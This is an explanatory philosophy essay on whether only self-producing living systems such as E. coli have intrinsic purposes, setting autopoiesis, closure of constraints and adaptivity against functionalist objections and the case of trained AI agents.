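# Whether only living things have purposes of their own: a principled criterion or biological chauvinism

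## Bacteria, trained agents and the idea of a purpose of one's own

In the philosophy of biology, a purpose is an end that helps to explain what a thing does or why it has its form. Digging explains the shape of a spade, and catching a train explains why a commuter hurries. The spade's purpose comes from the people who make and use it, but the commuter has hers whether or not anyone assigns it to her. Philosophers and theoretical biologists have long disagreed about which other things have purposes of their own. One influential answer is that only living things do. On this view, a bacterium has purposes of its own because it must keep rebuilding itself to go on existing, and a machine that does not do this has none, however capable it is.

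AI agents, which pursue long tasks with little supervision, challenge the view that only living things have purposes of their own. Comparing the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with a trained AI agent is a good way to test this view, because biologists know in detail how the bacterium finds food and engineers know roughly how training produced the agent's behavior.

### How a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

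*E. coli* lives in the gut and swims by turning its flagella, long helical filaments with a motor at the base of each. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a nearly straight line, called a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, turning on the spot before it sets off in a new direction. Howard Berg's tracking studies revealed this pattern in the 1970s, according to *The type IV pilus steering committee*, a review of how bacteria steer. *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis* says that a run typically lasts about a second, at about 20 micrometres a second, and a tumble about a tenth of a second. Where the water is the same everywhere, runs and tumbles add up to a random walk.

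Sugar that is denser in one direction than in another biases the walk. Biologists call movement of this kind chemotaxis. Most bacteria are too small to compare the concentration at one end of the body with that at the other, as *Biocharts*, a paper on modelling biological systems, explains, so *E. coli* compares the present with the recent past. The mechanism runs as follows:

- Receptor proteins in the cell's membrane bind molecules of the attractant, so the share of occupied receptors follows the concentration outside.
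- The receptors control an enzyme inside the cell that attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY that carries phosphate diffuses to the motors and, as *Developing Stochastic Models for Spatial Inference* describes, makes a reversal more probable, and with it a tumble.
- When the concentration rises, less CheY carries phosphate, the motors keep turning counterclockwise, and the run goes on for longer.
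- When the concentration stops changing, the receptors adapt and the cell goes back to its usual rate of tumbling, whether sugar is scarce or plentiful at that spot.

The bacterial chemotaxis circuit is very sensitive. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* puts the smallest change in receptor occupancy that the circuit can detect at about one part in a thousand. It is also very simple. The cell climbs the gradient by delaying its turns while conditions are improving, without ever picking a heading.

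This account of bacterial behaviour does not use the word "purpose", but the behaviour still differs from the motion of a planet. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) write that an observer can describe a bacterium as failing to move up a sugar gradient, whereas it makes little sense to accuse a planet of failing to follow its orbit. Failure requires a standard by which one state or act counts as better or worse than another, which philosophers call a norm. The dispute is about where the norm comes from.

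### What training does to an AI agent

An AI agent of 2026 consists of a large neural network with some ordinary software around it. The network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. Engineers start with random parameters and have the network predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in text from books, websites and computer code. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the prediction error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text fluently.

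In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the network attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A scoring procedure marks each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer. It describes the method as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

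Developers then usually freeze the parameters and connect the network to tools. A user types an instruction, and the network outputs an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the network outputs a signal that the work is finished. If a test fails, the agent will commonly try another repair. Like the bacterium, it adjusts its actions to the circumstances, tends towards the same outcome, and can fail to reach it.

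Training resembles evolution more than it resembles the bacterium's climb up the gradient. Natural selection built the receptors and the CheY circuit that each cell inherits, much as the training algorithm built the dispositions with which the agent starts work. But a cell that keeps missing its food runs out of energy and dies, while an agent can fail at every task without any change to its parameters, which are stored on chips that a company powers and technicians repair.

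How much such agents can do is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a "time horizon": the length of task, timed by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes about half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed at the human times for them. Equal ratios on the scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

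The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that the newest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but this figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. Results from workplaces are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

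A bacterium can do none of this. On the life-based view it nonetheless has something that the agent lacks.

### The verdict under dispute

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) hold that only cells can express even minimal agency, which on their definition requires a system to act on its surroundings for its own benefit and by its own norms. When a machine appears to be an agent, they say, the agency belongs to the people who built it. They conclude that AI is unlikely ever to produce an artefact with its own agency.

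Soto and Sonnenschein rest this conclusion on several grounds. One is that an AI system could not maintain itself, reproduce, or generate its own hardware. They also stress that every organism comes from an earlier organism, and that the functions of living things are inseparable from the particular molecules that compose them. A person could accept the point about self-maintenance and think ancestry and molecules irrelevant. The life-based criterion, as its more careful defenders frame it, requires only self-maintenance. On their view, a system has purposes of its own only if it produces itself and is precarious, meaning that its parts would run down without the activity of the whole. They reason that if a thing's existence depends on what it does, it has something to succeed or fail at.

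Framed this way, the criterion does not exclude artefacts as such. Barandiaran and Egbert write that norms for artificial systems have "thus far" always come from a designer, a user or an observer. The qualification matters because, in the same paper, they build a computer model of a minimal metabolism that swims towards better conditions. By this criterion, a chemist who made a self-producing cell from scratch would have made something with purposes. The trained agent fails the criterion because of what it does and does not do, not because it was made in a laboratory.

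### Whose goal is it?

Here, behaviour counts as goal-directed if it tends towards some outcome from a range of starting points, adjusts when circumstances change, and can fail. *E. coli*, for example, reaches the sugar from whichever side it starts. The definition deliberately leaves open who or what the goal belongs to, so both the bacterium and the agent meet it.

An intrinsic purpose is a goal that belongs to a system because of what the system itself is or does. A thirsty dog's search for water is one of the least controversial examples. A derived purpose, such as a coffee machine's purpose of making coffee, is a goal that a system has only because a designer, user or observer gives it one. Barandiaran and Egbert bring out the difference by asking when an artefact counts as broken. The same object can be broken for one use and good for another, as when a coffee machine that no longer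 heats water is used as a doorstop, and nothing in the object settles which description is right.

Neither definition mentions life, so a reader can accept the distinction and still reject the claim that only living things fall on the intrinsic side. Trained agents also fit the two definitions less neatly than coffee machines do. When a user tells an agent to fix a fault in a program, that goal plainly comes from the user. But no engineer wrote down the agent's standing dispositions. Engineers chose the data and the scoring procedure, and the training algorithm produced the dispositions, sometimes with results that nobody wanted. If a model acquires a tendency that its makers never intended and its users never asked for, it is awkward to say that either group gave it that goal. Defenders of the life-based criterion can answer that an observer is reading the goal into the behaviour, as Barandiaran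 and Egbert's wording allows. But the same answer can be given for the bacterium, so they need a reason to reject it there.

The main opposition to the criterion comes from functionalism, the view that mental states and goals depend on what a state does in a system, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, thirst is whatever state arises from a lack of water and drives the search for it, in a dog or in a creature with no neurons. Functionalists rely on multiple realisability, the idea that the same state or process can exist in different materials, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time. Soto and Sonnenschein accept this for tools such as hammers, which people can make from various materials, but deny it for organisms. If functionalists are right about goals, the agent's failure to build its own chips looks irrelevant, provided some state inside it does what a goal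 does.

Biological chauvinism means denying a mental or goal-directed property to non-living systems for a reason that has no bearing on the property. An example is the view that no machine could ever remember a face, solely because machines have no blood. The opposite fault, liberalism, is granting such a property to systems that plainly lack it, as when someone says that a river wants to reach the sea. The philosopher Ned Block famously argued that functionalists are open to this objection, because many systems can fill a loosely defined role. A satisfactory account of purpose has to avoid both faults. Requiring carbon chemistry would exclude the river but invite the charge of chauvinism. If an account instead counted everything that settles into a stable end state, it would avoid that charge but have to include the river.

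### Purpose, consciousness and intelligence

A purpose does not obviously require consciousness, or felt experience. A sleeping person's body regulates its temperature, and can fail to, without anyone attending to it. Those who credit *E. coli* with purposes need not suppose that it feels anything as it swims. Soto and Sonnenschein set out to use a definition that fits the simplest agents and to leave aside the study of human agency in terms of consciousness, beliefs and reason, but in their conclusions they list sentience, the capacity to feel, among the salient features of organisms. The slip is easy to make, and it makes the criterion seem better supported than it is. Many readers feel sure that a language model has no experiences, and they can mistake that confidence for a reason to think it has no goals. That conclusion would need a further argument.

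Intelligence, the ability to solve a wide range of problems, is also distinct from having purposes of one's own. METR's time horizons measure how long a task a model can complete, and a model with a horizon of a week could still have only goals that came from its users. A bacterium would score zero on METR's tasks, but that would not change the minds of those who think it has purposes of its own. Scores on these tasks therefore neither refute nor support the life-based criterion.

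### What has to be settled

Receptors, CheY and motors already account for each run and tumble. The circuit, as biologists describe it, tracks changes in chemical concentration and does not separately check whether the cell is well fed. Defenders of the criterion must explain what precariousness, the cell's need to rebuild itself, adds to that account.

The charge of chauvinism raises the question of whether being alive is relevant to having purposes. Everything that undisputedly has purposes is alive, but these things also share cells, ancestors and much of their chemistry, and a feature isn't relevant just because every known case has it. For self-production to be a principled criterion, it has to matter to having a goal in a way that having blood does not matter to remembering a face.

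It is also unclear whether the criterion is a definition or a finding. If "purpose of one's own" simply means a goal grounded in self-maintenance, the trained agent lacks one by definition, and no experiment on agents could show otherwise. If the criterion is a finding about purposes that people could already identify in some other way, its defenders have to say what that way is and what they would accept as a counterexample.

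## How self-maintenance is said to give an organism its own purposes

*E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient using receptors and motors that wear out. Its proteins lose their shape, its membrane leaks, and it replaces the damaged parts using material and energy from food. Swimming toward sugar therefore helps keep the bacterium in existence. Defenders of the life-based criterion think that this loop gives the bacterium purposes of its own. Their argument developed over two centuries, often because someone noticed that the current version also applied to something that plainly has no purposes.

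### Kant and Jonas on things that make themselves

In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant called an organism a "natural purpose", meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself. Its parts exist by means of one another and for one another's sake, and they produce one another. The wheels of a watch also work together, but they don't make one another. Kant rejected the popular practice of inferring a thing's purpose from its usefulness to something else. Rivers carry boats, for example, but that is no reason to think they exist for the sake of navigation.

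According to Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, Kant held that human beings have to judge organisms as purposive but cannot know whether they are. He thought science could explain things only mechanically, from the parts to the whole, whereas in an organism the whole also seems to determine the parts. He doubted that another Newton would ever explain a blade of grass in mechanical terms.

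Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, thought that Kant had been too pessimistic, and they drew on two later bodies of work to explain why. One was the philosophy of Hans Jonas, who started from metabolism, the chemical process by which a living thing breaks down food and rebuilds itself. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, a bacterium remains the same bacterium by constantly replacing its matter, and it dies if the exchange stops. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement, since it exists only because of what it does. He also saw a kind of freedom in metabolism, because a cell doesn't depend on any particular atoms, though it always needs some.

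Weber and Varela go further, arguing that because an organism can always perish, it has a concern to avoid perishing, and that this concern gives even the simplest organism a subjective perspective. "Concern" and "perspective" are words for minds, and a fact about chemical turnover does not by itself justify them. Jonas supported such words by appealing to human experience. We know at first hand what it is to strive to go on living, and because we are alive ourselves, we recognise the same striving in bacteria that swim away from a repellent. This recognition is weak evidence that bacteria strive, since people also see striving in cartoon triangles that chase one another. An argument about purpose can leave it aside and rely on the narrower point that an organism's existence depends on what it does.

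### A network that makes its own parts

The other body of work was the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela himself had developed with Humberto Maturana in Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s. Jonas had reflected on metabolism as a philosopher, while Maturana and Varela offered a definition that a biologist could check against a cell. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce and destroy components. The components must continually regenerate the network that produces them, and they must make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

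*E. coli* satisfies both conditions. Its enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, break down sugar and turn the products into building blocks for lipids and new enzymes. The lipids form the membrane, which keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue. A growing salt crystal is also a distinct unit, but it only collects salt already in the water around it.

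Weber and Varela derive two kinds of purpose from this organisation. The basic one is the maintenance of the organism's own identity. The other concerns the organism's surroundings, some of which affect that maintenance and some of which don't. They illustrate this second kind with Varela's remark that sucrose has no significance as food except when a bacterium swims up a gradient of it and uses the molecules to keep itself going. The chemistry of sucrose is the same either way, but on this view the bacterium adds a standpoint from which one concentration is better than another.

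Weber and Varela assert more than they argue for the decisive claim that self-production "is already and inevitably a self-affirmation". They acknowledge that a biochemist can describe the whole circuit of membrane and metabolism from the outside, and reply that this does not stop the circuit from also establishing a point of view. That is true, but it does not show that the circuit does so. Most later work has tried to supply the missing argument by specifying more exactly what kind of circuit is involved.

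Autopoiesis also has a narrow scope, because Maturana and Varela defined it for the single cell. Weber and Varela deny that a many-celled animal is itself an autopoietic unit, since its organs do not construct one another as the parts of a cell do. They trace its autonomy largely to its nervous system. Varela had already proposed a more general notion in 1979 to cover animals and networks such as the immune system.

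### Closed networks and precarious ones

Di Paolo and Thompson's chapter *The Enactive Approach* sets out enactivism, the view that cognition depends on a living body that maintains itself. The general notion is operational closure, which they explain as a pattern that a scientist could find by experiment.

The scientist in their example watches several processes and interferes with them one at a time. Sometimes this only alters another process, as when she turns down a thermostat and the room settles at a lower temperature. Sometimes it stops another process, as when she unplugs the air conditioner and nothing regulates the temperature any more. When disturbing one process stops another, the first was enabling the second, and she draws an arrow from the first to the second. If every process in a group has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member, the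 group is operationally closed.

In *E. coli*, the membrane and many of the reactions inside the cell enable each other. Without the membrane, the enzymes would drift apart and the reactions would slow down or stop. The reactions, in turn, supply the material that repairs the membrane. A system closed in this way still depends on things outside it. Plants depend on sunlight, although the sun does not depend on plants, and a bacterium depends on sugar that it did not make.

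Closure matters for the ownership of goals because a goal can belong only to a definite system. Whether a thermostat includes the boiler or the wiring is a question of convenience. A scientist's interests also determine which processes in a cell she studies, and she will miss the loop if she ignores the membrane. But if the cell's processes do depend on one another in a loop, they do so regardless of her interests.

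Di Paolo and Thompson nonetheless think closure alone is too easy to achieve. Their counterexample is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes its state according to the states of its neighbours. Once the pattern has settled, each square keeps its state because its neighbours keep theirs. These dependencies form a closed network, yet nobody supposes the grid has purposes.

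They therefore add precariousness, and define a closed network as precarious if, without the enabling relations that the network provides, "a process belonging to the network will stop or run down". This condition is needed because a process may have more than one support, even though an enabling relation already means that one process stops when another does. Suppose a reaction needs warmth, and both the rest of the network and a heated room supply it. If the network disappears, the room will keep the reaction going, so the reaction is not precarious. The reactions in a bacterium in the gut have no second support, such as a chemist supplying purified enzymes.

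Precariousness also explains why a system has to be active. The settled grid can stay as it is without anything happening, but in a precarious network each process would stop without the effects of the others. Di Paolo and Thompson say that such a system must constantly counteract its own parts' tendency to stop, which takes energy and matter from outside. They call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious, and they maintain that researchers can tell by observation whether a system is autonomous.

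### Doing better or worse

Autonomy in this sense supplies a very coarse norm. A well-fed bacterium and a starving one are both alive, so if the only standard is continued existence, both meet it. In her doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), the philosopher Kathryn Nave describes the norm that comes from self-production as "all or nothing". But a swim up a sugar gradient seems to be something that can go more or less well.

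In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a remedy, which he called adaptivity. He thought that autopoiesis, as Maturana and Varela had formulated it, could not explain how things can matter to an organism to different degrees. His definition sets two conditions for a system whose state is nearing the limit of what it can survive. First, the system distinguishes tendencies that would carry it towards the limit from those that would carry it away, and acts differently in the two cases. Second, as a result, it turns the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or at least brings them closer to being safe, and so keeps itself from crossing the limit.

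A system that registered danger and did nothing would satisfy only the first clause. A cell that survived a hostile environment because of an unusually thick wall, without registering anything, would be merely robust. *E. coli* both detects a threat to its self-production and counters it before production fails. This happens when the cell runs short of amino acids, the units from which it builds proteins. Its ribosomes, which assemble the proteins, begin to stall. An enzyme attached to them then makes a signalling molecule that causes the cell to build fewer ribosomes and make more amino acids. Chemotaxis is a less clear example because its circuit does not detect whether the cell is well fed.

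Di Paolo and Thompson attribute adaptivity to "certain" autonomous systems, which implies that others could lack it. If the rest of the argument is sound, a system without adaptivity would still have survival as its purpose, but nothing short of death would count as failure from its own standpoint. Adaptivity adds degrees of better and worse to this norm, and the system itself acts on them. Enactivists call behaviour that follows such norms "sense-making".

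### Constraints that maintain one another

Other theorists kept the idea of closure but gave a different account of what the closed network consists of. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, observe that a cell is open to flows of energy and matter, yet closed in that its organisation sustains itself. They complain that the theory of autopoiesis never explained how this openness and closure are connected or which constituents form the closed part. Without an explanation, it is hard to say how a cell differs from other natural cycles, such as the water cycle.

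Their solution is to separate processes from constraints. Processes are the changes themselves, in which the cell uses up some things and produces others. Constraints are the structures that steer the changes and come through them unaltered. More exactly, take a process that turns A into B over a characteristic time τ. A structure C is a constraint on that process at time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

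- **Condition I.** At τ, B comes about differently when C acts on the process than when it does not.
- **Condition II.** At τ, the features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

*E. coli* has an enzyme, lactase, that splits lactose, the sugar in milk, into two simpler sugars. It meets the first condition because without an enzyme such a reaction runs far too slowly to be useful to a cell. Montévil and Mossio remark that it might take centuries. Lactase meets the second condition because it binds the lactose, releases the products and returns to its original shape. The lactose is not a constraint, since the reaction consumes it.

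Something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and the time that process takes. Lactase changes shape while it grips a lactose molecule, and it decays over hours or days, so it is conserved only at the time scale of the complete reaction. A constraint also supplies no energy or matter to the process. The energy arrives in the sugar and leaves as heat and waste, and the enzymes and the membrane channel it.

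Whether ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, counts as a constraint depends on which process one considers. A reaction that uses ATP consumes it as fuel. But when ATP carries energy from the breakdown of sugar to another reaction, the cell charges the molecule and then discharges it, leaving it as it was. Montévil and Mossio therefore count it as a constraint on the transfer of energy, but not on the reactions that consume it.

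Constraints eventually decay and have to be replaced. One constraint depends on another if the second steers a process that produces the features by which the first does its job. Lactase depends on ribosomes and on messenger RNA, the copy of a gene from which a ribosome reads a protein's sequence. The cell uses up neither in making one molecule of the enzyme. The dependence is direct if no later process contributes to the same feature. Messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of an enzyme the cell makes, but it affects their finished shape only indirectly, because other proteins help to fold the enzyme afterwards.

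A set of constraints is closed, on Montévil and Mossio's definition, if all of the following hold:

- Each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set.
- For each constraint in the set, at least one other in the set depends on it, whether directly or not.
- It is impossible to split the set into two closed sets.

The last requirement ensures that the definition picks out one system. Otherwise two unconnected bacteria would count together as a closed set.

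Here is a much simplified version of the set in *E. coli*:

| Structure | Process that it channels | What keeps it in existence |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Diffusion of molecules into and out of the cell | Enzymes that build lipids |
| Transport proteins | Entry of sugar | Ribosomes that build them, and the membrane that holds them in place |
| Metabolic enzymes | Breakdown of sugar, and the making of lipids and amino acids | Ribosomes |
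| Ribosomes | Assembly of proteins from amino acids | Enzymes that make the ribosomes' RNA, which ribosomes built earlier |

Every structure in the table depends on at least one other and contributes to at least one other. The membrane, for instance, keeps in the ingredients from which the ribosomes build proteins. The set also cannot be split into two closed halves. If ribosomes and enzymes made up one half, the other would be the membrane and the transport proteins, which cannot build lipids. The walls of a laboratory dish affect the cells by holding the broth in which the bacteria live, but the bacteria do nothing to maintain the walls, so the dish belongs to the environment.

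A ribosome takes about a minute to build a lactase molecule, which then splits each lactose molecule in a few milliseconds. The enzyme is a constraint that acts much faster than the cell makes it. Montévil and Mossio point out that a closed set must also contain a constraint that acts more slowly than the process that makes it. The cell makes each constraint at the pace at which its maker works. If every maker were slower than its product, tracing the loop backwards would lead to slower and slower processes and never return to the fast one at the start. Their example of a slow-acting constraint is the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which the body makes quickly and which acts on the slow hardening of bone. A snapshot of a cell therefore cannot show closure, because the dependencies appear only over a period long enough to include the slowest of them.

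The water cycle fails this test. Montévil and Mossio argue that clouds, rain, rivers and the sea are successive stages of one flow, and that none acts as a constraint on the others. The sun and the ground, which the cycle does not produce, are enough to explain it.

Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the constraints in any organism, so every actual description of closure is partial. They do not offer closure as a definition of an organism, and they leave open whether some non-living chemical systems might have it. If some do, "life-based" is a slightly inaccurate name for the criterion, because a system meets it by having the kind of organisation that living things have, even if it is not alive.

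### From closure to a goal

None of these definitions includes purpose. Gambarotto and Mossio connect them to purpose by comparing organisms with artefacts. They suggest that something has a purpose when it exists at least partly because of its effects. A coffee machine exists because it makes coffee, but making coffee does not produce coffee machines. A manufacturer who expects that effect has to build one, so the machine's purpose involves somebody else's goals. The effects of a bacterium's parts sustain those parts without anyone having to intervene. Gambarotto and Mossio therefore hold that what the system needs in order to exist can "legitimately be understood as the goal of its activities".

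*What makes biological organisation teleological?*, a paper that Gambarotto and Mossio build on, also connects self-maintenance to purpose, through the idea of self-determination. A biological system determines itself in that the effects of its activity help to determine the conditions of its own existence. The paper restricts the claim to systems that constrain themselves, so not every circular process in nature qualifies.

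Scientists have long distrusted goals in nature because a goal lies in the future, and a future event cannot cause a present one. Gambarotto and Mossio reply that their account does not require the future to cause the present. When *E. coli* swims towards sugar, it is alive and able to swim because earlier swims fed it, and the present swim helps it survive the next hour. The sugar it will reach does not cause the swim. The account also does not attribute an intention to the bacterium or appeal to any force unknown to chemistry.

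This reply shows that talk of goals is compatible with physics and chemistry, but it is harder to say whether such talk is correct. A sceptic can accept every dependence in the table above and still say that the cell's continued existence is merely a result of its activity that happens to make further activity possible. "Legitimately" here means only that a biologist may call it a goal. The comparison with artefacts gives some reason to do so. If an effect that explains why a coffee machine exists is its purpose, an effect that explains why a bacterium exists has a similar claim to be its purpose, and there is nobody else to whom that purpose could belong. However, the comparison might also suggest that purposes come from people who want things, and no such person is involved in the bacterium's case.

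Gambarotto and Mossio think that full autonomy requires more than closure. The system must also act on its environment in ways that promote its own maintenance, and regulate what it does when conditions change. The second requirement is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity, so the enactivists and the theorists of constraints agree on this point.

### The control centre and the bacterium

Nave thinks that the enactivists' version, closure among precarious processes, is still too general to separate organisms from machines. Her main example is the UK National Grid's Electricity Control Centre, which is partly automated. It monitors millions of sensors and keeps the voltage on the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, it can instruct the Dinorwig power station to release water stored near the top of a mountain, and it uses AI systems to forecast surges and outages. Nave sees no reason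 in principle why it could not become fully automatic.

The control centre also runs on electricity. If it failed to match supply to demand, there would be a blackout, and the centre would shut down once its backup generators gave out. Because the centre and the grid keep each other running, their activities seem to form an operationally closed pair of processes. The pair also seems precarious, since neither process would continue for long without the other. By the enactivists' definition, the national grid would arguably be autonomous, and so have purposes of its own.

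Nave distinguishes the control centre from a cell by what happens when the energy supply stops. When the control centre loses power, its silicon transistors and copper wires remain in place, so it can carry on as before once power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and they last only as long as the metabolic activity they make possible keeps repairing and replacing them. If the flow of energy and matter stops, the cell disintegrates and cannot restart. One activity depends on another in the control centre, but a cell also has what Nave calls a dependence "of existence upon activity".

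The more important difference between the bacterium and the control centre is what renews their parts. The bacterium's own activity makes its enzymes, whereas engineers make the control centre's copper wire, for reasons of their own. The difference in how quickly the parts decay is arguably a matter of degree. Copper corrodes and transistors fail too, only more slowly than enzymes do, and Di Paolo and Thompson concede that every material process is precarious if one waits long enough.

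Nave therefore adopts closure of constraints in place of closure among processes. The control centre's processes are closed, but its constraints are not. Its wires meet both of Montévil and Mossio's conditions for a constraint, since they channel the current and are not changed by it, but nothing else in the centre produces them. Montévil and Mossio hint at the same contrast when they note that a computer's components do not disintegrate if someone takes the machine apart.

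Nave also criticizes the broader view that having a goal is just a matter of keeping oneself stable. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby thought that an animal adapting to a new environment differs from a pendulum returning to rest only in that it regains stability in a more complicated way. Nave finds the same assumption in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical framework on which living things survive by avoiding states that are improbable for them. She argues that if this view were right, goals would be either everywhere or nowhere. Her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) extends this criticism, and the podcast Brain Inspired reports that she again recommends closure of constraints as the alternative.

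Nave also argues against the idea that goals are only ever a convenient way of describing things. Even if the control centre merely serves our goal of 400 kilovolts, our own goals need an explanation, because other things can have purposes relative to us only if we have purposes that are not relative to anybody else. This is a good reason to think that intrinsic purposes exist somewhere, but it doesn't settle where they begin. A functionalist could agree that they exist and say that they begin with creatures that have beliefs and desires, rather than with bacteria.

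Nave thinks a bacterium probably lacks the flexibility and self-modelling that caring requires, but has something it could in principle learn to care about. The control centre has nothing of the kind, and she thinks connecting it to even the largest language model would make no difference. In her account, the need comes first and caring may or may not develop from it. This is a more modest claim than Weber and Varela's, for whom concern is there from the start.

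### The argument step by step

The strongest version of the case combines the closure of constraints with Di Paolo's adaptivity. It runs as follows:

1. The structures that make up a bacterium, such as its membrane, enzymes and ribosomes, channel the energy and matter that flow through it, and they decay unless something replaces them. This is a biological claim, and well established.
2. These structures depend on one another for their replacement, so they form a closed set of constraints. This too is a biological claim, although nobody has described the whole set for any organism.
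3. The bacterium therefore exists because of its own earlier activity, and it will go on existing only if the activity continues.
4. When a system exists because of its own activity in this way, its continued existence is a goal of that activity. The goal belongs to the system, because no designer, user or observer has to supply it. No experiment on cells could confirm this step, since it concerns what it takes to be a goal.
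5. Such a goal brings a norm with it. What helps the system to go on existing is better for it, and what hinders it is worse. If the system is adaptive, it also acts on the difference.
6. A bacterium therefore has intrinsic purposes.
7. Nothing has intrinsic purposes in any other way. This is a separate premise, and the facts about bacteria do not support it, because self-maintenance could be one source of purpose among several.
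8. Only precarious, self-producing systems, then, have intrinsic purposes, and any other system, including a trained agent that does not maintain itself, has at most derived ones.

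## Which systems the criterion admits and which it excludes

Defenders of the life-based criterion developed it with cells like *E. coli* in mind, so *E. coli* meets it, as expected. A candle flame, a beehive and a bacterial spore are harder to classify. The flame lasts only as long as it keeps burning, the beehive replaces its own members, and the spore is alive but does almost nothing to stay that way. Classifying them requires a more exact list of what a system must do to meet the criterion.

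### Three conditions on agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), supplied a list that many later writers use. On their definition, an agent is a system that meets three conditions:

- Individuality: the system is a distinct individual, and its boundary is its own work rather than a designer's or an observer's.
- Asymmetry: the system and its surroundings affect each other, but the system is the source of its activity and adjusts the exchange.
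- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms, and the norms come from the system.

Tomczyk (2025) discusses two cases in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. People with Parkinson's disease are distinct individuals, and their tremors start inside them, but a tremor is not something they do, because it serves no norm of theirs. When a cat carries her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the source of the movement.

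Enactivists explain individuality by self-production, and they take the most basic norm to be staying in existence. On this reading, individuality and normativity together are roughly equivalent to the life-based criterion. Agency also requires asymmetry, meaning that the system acts on its surroundings, so a self-producing system that never did so could have a purpose of its own without being an agent.

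As Tomczyk points out, none of the three conditions mentions life. Barandiaran and colleagues write that the organisation they define is "not restricted to living organisms", although Tomczyk reads them as holding that only living things have it at present.

The table applies the conditions to *E. coli* and seven other cases. Precariousness has its own column because a system can be precarious without meeting any of the three conditions.

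| System | Precarious? | Makes its own parts (individuality)? | Source of its own activity (asymmetry)? | Acts by its own norms (normativity)? | Purposes of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hurricane | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | No, unless it has closure |
| Virus particle | No | No, the host cell makes them | No | No | No |
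| Dormant spore | Hardly, while dormant | Only before and after dormancy | Partly | Disputed | Disputed |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, though some would deny it |
| Battery-seeking robot | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Language-model agent | No | No | Partly | No | No |

### Flames and storms

A burning candle nearly meets the criterion. The flame's heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, giving off more heat. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. By Di Paolo and Thompson's test, the processes are operationally closed, and they are also precarious because nothing else keeps them going.

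But the flame makes no lasting structures. The wick guides the molten wax, but a candlemaker supplied it and the flame uses it up. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, groups candle flames with eddies and hurricanes as dissipative systems, which persist by running down a source of energy. He counts organisms as dissipative systems too, but says they also have what Montévil and Mossio call closure of constraints. Requiring closure of constraints excludes the flame, whereas requiring only closure among processes does not.

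A hurricane is a harder case. Warm sea water evaporates, and the damp air rises and condenses, releasing heat that lowers the pressure at the centre and draws in more air across the water. The storm itself forms the ring of cloud around the eye, which steers this flow. The ring lasts far longer than any parcel of air takes to pass through it, so it comes close to Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint. But a closed set needs at least two constraints that maintain each other, and it is debatable whether the eye, the ring and the spiral bands are separate structures or parts of a single pattern of flow. Montévil and Mossio reject the water cycle because its stages belong to one flow, and they would probably reject the storm for the same reason.

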